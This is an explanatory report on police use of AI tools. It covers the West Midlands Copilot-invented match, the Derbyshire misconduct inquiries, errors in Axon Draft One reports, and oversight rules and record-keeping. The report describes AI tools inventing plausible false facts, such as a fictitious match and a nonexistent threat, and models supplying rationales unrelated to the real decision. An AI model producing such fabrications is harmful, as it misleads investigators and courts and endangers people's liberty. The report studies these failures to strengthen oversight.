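Copilot produced the first claim. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, later called the second claim a "professional assumption". The Home Affairs Committee says the false claims about the fans' behaviour were partly AI-generated, but does not say which ones AI produced.

Several ordinary checks could have caught these errors. The force has an intelligence structure that should validate such material, but some of it bypassed that structure. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The force had already assessed official Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police disposed of his handwritten notes after typing them up, so the inspectorate couldn't establish what the Dutch had said. Cooke also found that the most senior level of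 the force had apparently approved the report. The Home Affairs Committee thought the advisory group did not challenge the report enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

When MPs first asked about the match, Guildford blamed "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI and that an officer had "basically Googled" earlier fixtures, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Meanwhile, someone else from the force had told the inspectorate that the match was "an AI hallucination" from a Copilot search. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and nobody had told him about it before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not finding out.

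### Confirmation bias, and what the case leaves open

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the fans influenced both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them. The pattern of the errors supports this. Apart from the invented match, every inaccuracy on the list made the fans or the disorder look worse than the evidence did. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. (Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.)

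The force also gave too little weight to intelligence, which it rated as high-confidence, of a call among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force's evidence to the advisory group focused heavily on the danger from the fans, not the danger to them. Nobody has blamed Copilot for this imbalance, and a reviewer who looked up every claim in the report could have corrected all eight inaccuracies without noticing it.

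The case provides little evidence about reasoning chains. The one error that investigators have clearly traced to Copilot was a false fact that passed review. There is no sign that Copilot displayed any steps leading to it, or that such steps persuaded anyone, so we can't tell whether visible reasoning would have made the error easier or harder to catch. We also can't conclude that the force would have given different advice without AI, because its officers had already turned against admitting the fans after talking to the Dutch police and reading the Dutch reports.

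The invented match resembles S3, the claim in the catering case that the recipient of the wire had no trading history. Both are plausible details that fit an existing suspicion, and nobody traced either to a source, though looking up Maccabi's past fixtures would have taken a few minutes.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, as well as that of three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had made no findings by then and stressed that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

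### Two allegations in Derbyshire

Two inquiries into Derbyshire Constabulary, another English force, involve AI more directly in casework. So far, both concern allegations only.

TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating a senior detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used Copilot during criminal investigations to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and allegedly entered sensitive case information into it. The detective's force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. The force reviewed the detective's use and referred the matter to the IOPC in June 2026. The IOPC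 has made no finding.

The other inquiry is about evidence. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the force opened a criminal investigation into whether an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. Simon Thorne, who teaches computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) that several rape convictions are under review. The officer allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. No one had been charged by late August. An anonymous summary, *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, says that the two inquiries concern different officers.

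If the allegation about evidence is true, the main problem was dishonesty, and a better way of displaying or auditing a model's reasoning would hardly have prevented it. The allegation about decisions is more relevant to this report. A detective who makes a decision and then has a model justify it may file a rationale unrelated to the actual reason. The rationale could be well argued and supported by the evidence, and a supervisor reading it would have no way to tell that the detective had decided for another reason. It is for the IOPC to establish whether anything like this happened in Derbyshire.

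### AI-drafted police reports

Drafting routine reports is a much more common use of AI. Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and writes a report, which the officer edits and approves. Hundreds of US police departments use it. According to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026), officers who tried it in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of some reports themselves.

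Fradella and White, professors of criminology and criminal justice, call the early evidence unpromising. They report that studies have found no time savings and have found that errors can remain even when officers review the drafts. One of the studies, from 2024, covered 85 officers and 755 reports.

In one example, an Australian officer testing the tool on a past case caught a mistake in a draft. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage she said there had been no threats. Another draft, from Utah, which TechSpot also mentions, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The microphone had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Someone caught the error before the officer submitted the report.

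People caught both errors, so the examples don't show how often others get through, but they do suggest that plausible errors are the kind that will. Anyone who reads the draft will notice the frog, but the false threat looks like an ordinary sentence. To catch it, a reviewer has to remember what the woman said or watch the footage again. The officer who was at the scene has a better chance of catching it than a supervisor who was not.

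Errors that survive review matter more because nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. Fradella and White point out that when a defendant pleads guilty, the police report is often the main account of events used to resolve the case.

Draft One describes events without arguing for a conclusion, so these findings apply more to invented and altered facts than to weak inferences.

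### What the law and official guidance require

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, makers of systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

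Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer. The article does not require anyone to check the steps of an argument. It has a stricter rule for software that identifies people from a distance, such as by matching faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police.

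High-risk systems include those that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A tool that only does preparatory work may not count as high-risk. A model that a bank uses to detect fraud generally doesn't either, so the article would probably not protect the caterer. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, so an agency should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies.

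The UK has no equivalent law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal position "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. Police forces have guidance instead, much of it from PoliceAI, a national centre that began work in April 2026. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Home Office factsheet, explains that PoliceAI will test tools and publish a register of those that forces use, with the purpose, risks and safeguards of each. Each force's chief officer, not PoliceAI, will still decide whether to use a tool and whether to act on what it produces.

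IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that several forces had begun using commercial tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them. Alex Murray, who heads the PoliceAI centre, stopped some of these projects, saying "We need to slow it down a bit." The pause may be short, because according to Thorne, PoliceAI is itself developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

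The most practical guidance for individual officers is a course that the centre helped to develop. The course, described in the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), takes about ten minutes and teaches officers to check everything Copilot produces by considering its source, sense and impact. Officers remain accountable for whatever they use, and they need specific approval to use Copilot for material that forms part of the evidential process.

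Some US states have passed laws on AI-drafted police reports. Utah's Senate Bill 180, from 2025, requires a notice on any police report written wholly or partly with generative AI, and the author must certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also requires the report to name the AI program and the officer to sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the program and which recordings the program worked from.

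| Rule | What a person must do | Must anyone check the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to interpret, question and override the output | No; the system must make oversight possible |
| UK police training | Check the output's source, sense and impact | No explicit duty, but checking the source covers factual claims |
| PoliceAI's planned register | Describe each tool, its risks and its safeguards | No; it covers tools, not cases |
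| Utah SB 180 | Disclose the AI and certify a review for accuracy | No; a signature is enough |
| California SB 524 | Disclose the AI, sign for the facts, keep the first draft | No, but others can compare the draft with the final report |

None of these rules requires an investigator to ask whether an inference follows or what the model left out. An officer could comply with both American laws and still sign a report that omits the innocent explanation, even though every sentence in it is true.

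### A record that someone else can use

Thorne lists questions that a defence lawyer could ask after learning that the police used AI. They include what information the model received, what it produced, whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence, and whether anyone added, removed or altered anything. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards won't answer these questions, because it will only produce a new rationale.

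The investigator therefore has to save the answers at the time. For the catering case, the record would need to contain:

| Item | In the catering case | What a later reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and conversation | "We already think the owner is laundering money" | See the suspicion, and run the question again without it |
| Model, version, settings and date | The exact model, not just the name of the vendor's product | Repeat the test on the same model, if it is still available |
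| Files supplied, and files held back | E1, E2 and E4 supplied; E3, the oven invoice, not supplied | Tell whether the model ignored the invoice or never received it |
| Complete output, unedited | S1 to S4, and any summary of the trace | Repeat the claim-by-claim audit, and compare the output with the final report |
| Checks made, by whom and when | "S3: searched the file and the company register, found nothing" | See which claims nobody checked |
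| Reasons for the decision | "Escalated because the supplier has no record of the sale" | Judge the decision without relying on the model |

A reviewer can repeat the audit from such a record but may not be able to reproduce the output, since answers vary between runs and companies retire old models, so the saved output is essential. If the model is no longer available, a reviewer can still compare S3 with the file, but can't test whether rewording would have changed the recommendation. An agency that expects its cases to reach court years later has a reason to prefer a model it can download and keep.

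The record should include every run. If an investigator asks ten times, gets "escalate" six times and saves one of those six, the file makes the model's answers look far more consistent than they were. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose unused material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the accused. A run that recommended closing the alert because of the oven invoice could well qualify.

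It also matters when records are made. Cooke criticised West Midlands Police for writing some of its records long after the events they described. If the force had saved the Copilot query with the report, Guildford could have answered the MPs correctly in December. Instead, the correct answer took a second hearing and an inspection. Software can save prompts and outputs automatically, which is more reliable than asking officers to remember. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but a serious criminal case can easily take longer than that to reach trial.

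Automatic logging only works for tools that the agency knows about. The lawyer James Arrowsmith points out in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) that AI has entered workplaces through search engines and browser plug-ins. An officer may look something up without thinking of it as using AI. Requiring a source for every fact is probably safer than asking officers to declare when they used AI, because a source requirement would have exposed the invented match even if nobody had mentioned Copilot.

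The log also needs protection, because it may contain as much sensitive material as the case file. The West Midlands report included intelligence that the force should have redacted, and someone leaked it to the press.

### Protection or paperwork?

The argument for these duties is that defendants need information they can't otherwise get. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people are often unaware that AI is used in ways that affect them. A defendant who doesn't know that software drafted the report has no reason to ask for the first draft, and one about to plead guilty may have only days to find a mistake. California's rule lets a lawyer check the draft against the footage and see what the officer changed or failed to change. The duty may also make officers more careful, because they know someone could make this comparison later.

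The opposing argument is that officers will sign the form without carefully checking the report. A signature looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on the report or ten seconds. Thorne notes that checking every significant claim uses up some of the time the software was meant to save, so busy officers have a constant reason to skim. A signed form may do harm if prosecutors and supervisors take it as proof that somebody checked.

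Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes a case that supports this objection, although it involved face recognition and not a language model. Police arrested a Tennessee woman in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after software matched her face. She stayed in jail until 24 December. The software's maker said that trained officers had to corroborate any match independently. Vagle writes that the woman could prove she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and that it's unclear how much corroboration took place.

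The objection is strong against a bare signature but weaker against a record of specific checks. A reviewer can almost never disprove "I have reviewed this report" but can test "I compared the claim about the river with the Dutch reports" in minutes. In the West Midlands case, the second statement would have been false, or making the comparison would have led the officer to correct the report. Such entries take longer to write, so an agency could require them only for the claims the conclusion depends on, along with a note of what the investigator searched for and didn't find.

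Detailed records are useless if nobody reads them. Defence lawyers will examine some of them, but many cases end in a quick plea, and a customer whose bank closes an account may never see the file. An agency could have a second investigator repeat the audit on a random sample of cases, including ones that ended without a dispute, and count the errors the first investigator missed. The results would also provide evidence on whether the duties work, which neither side of the argument has yet.
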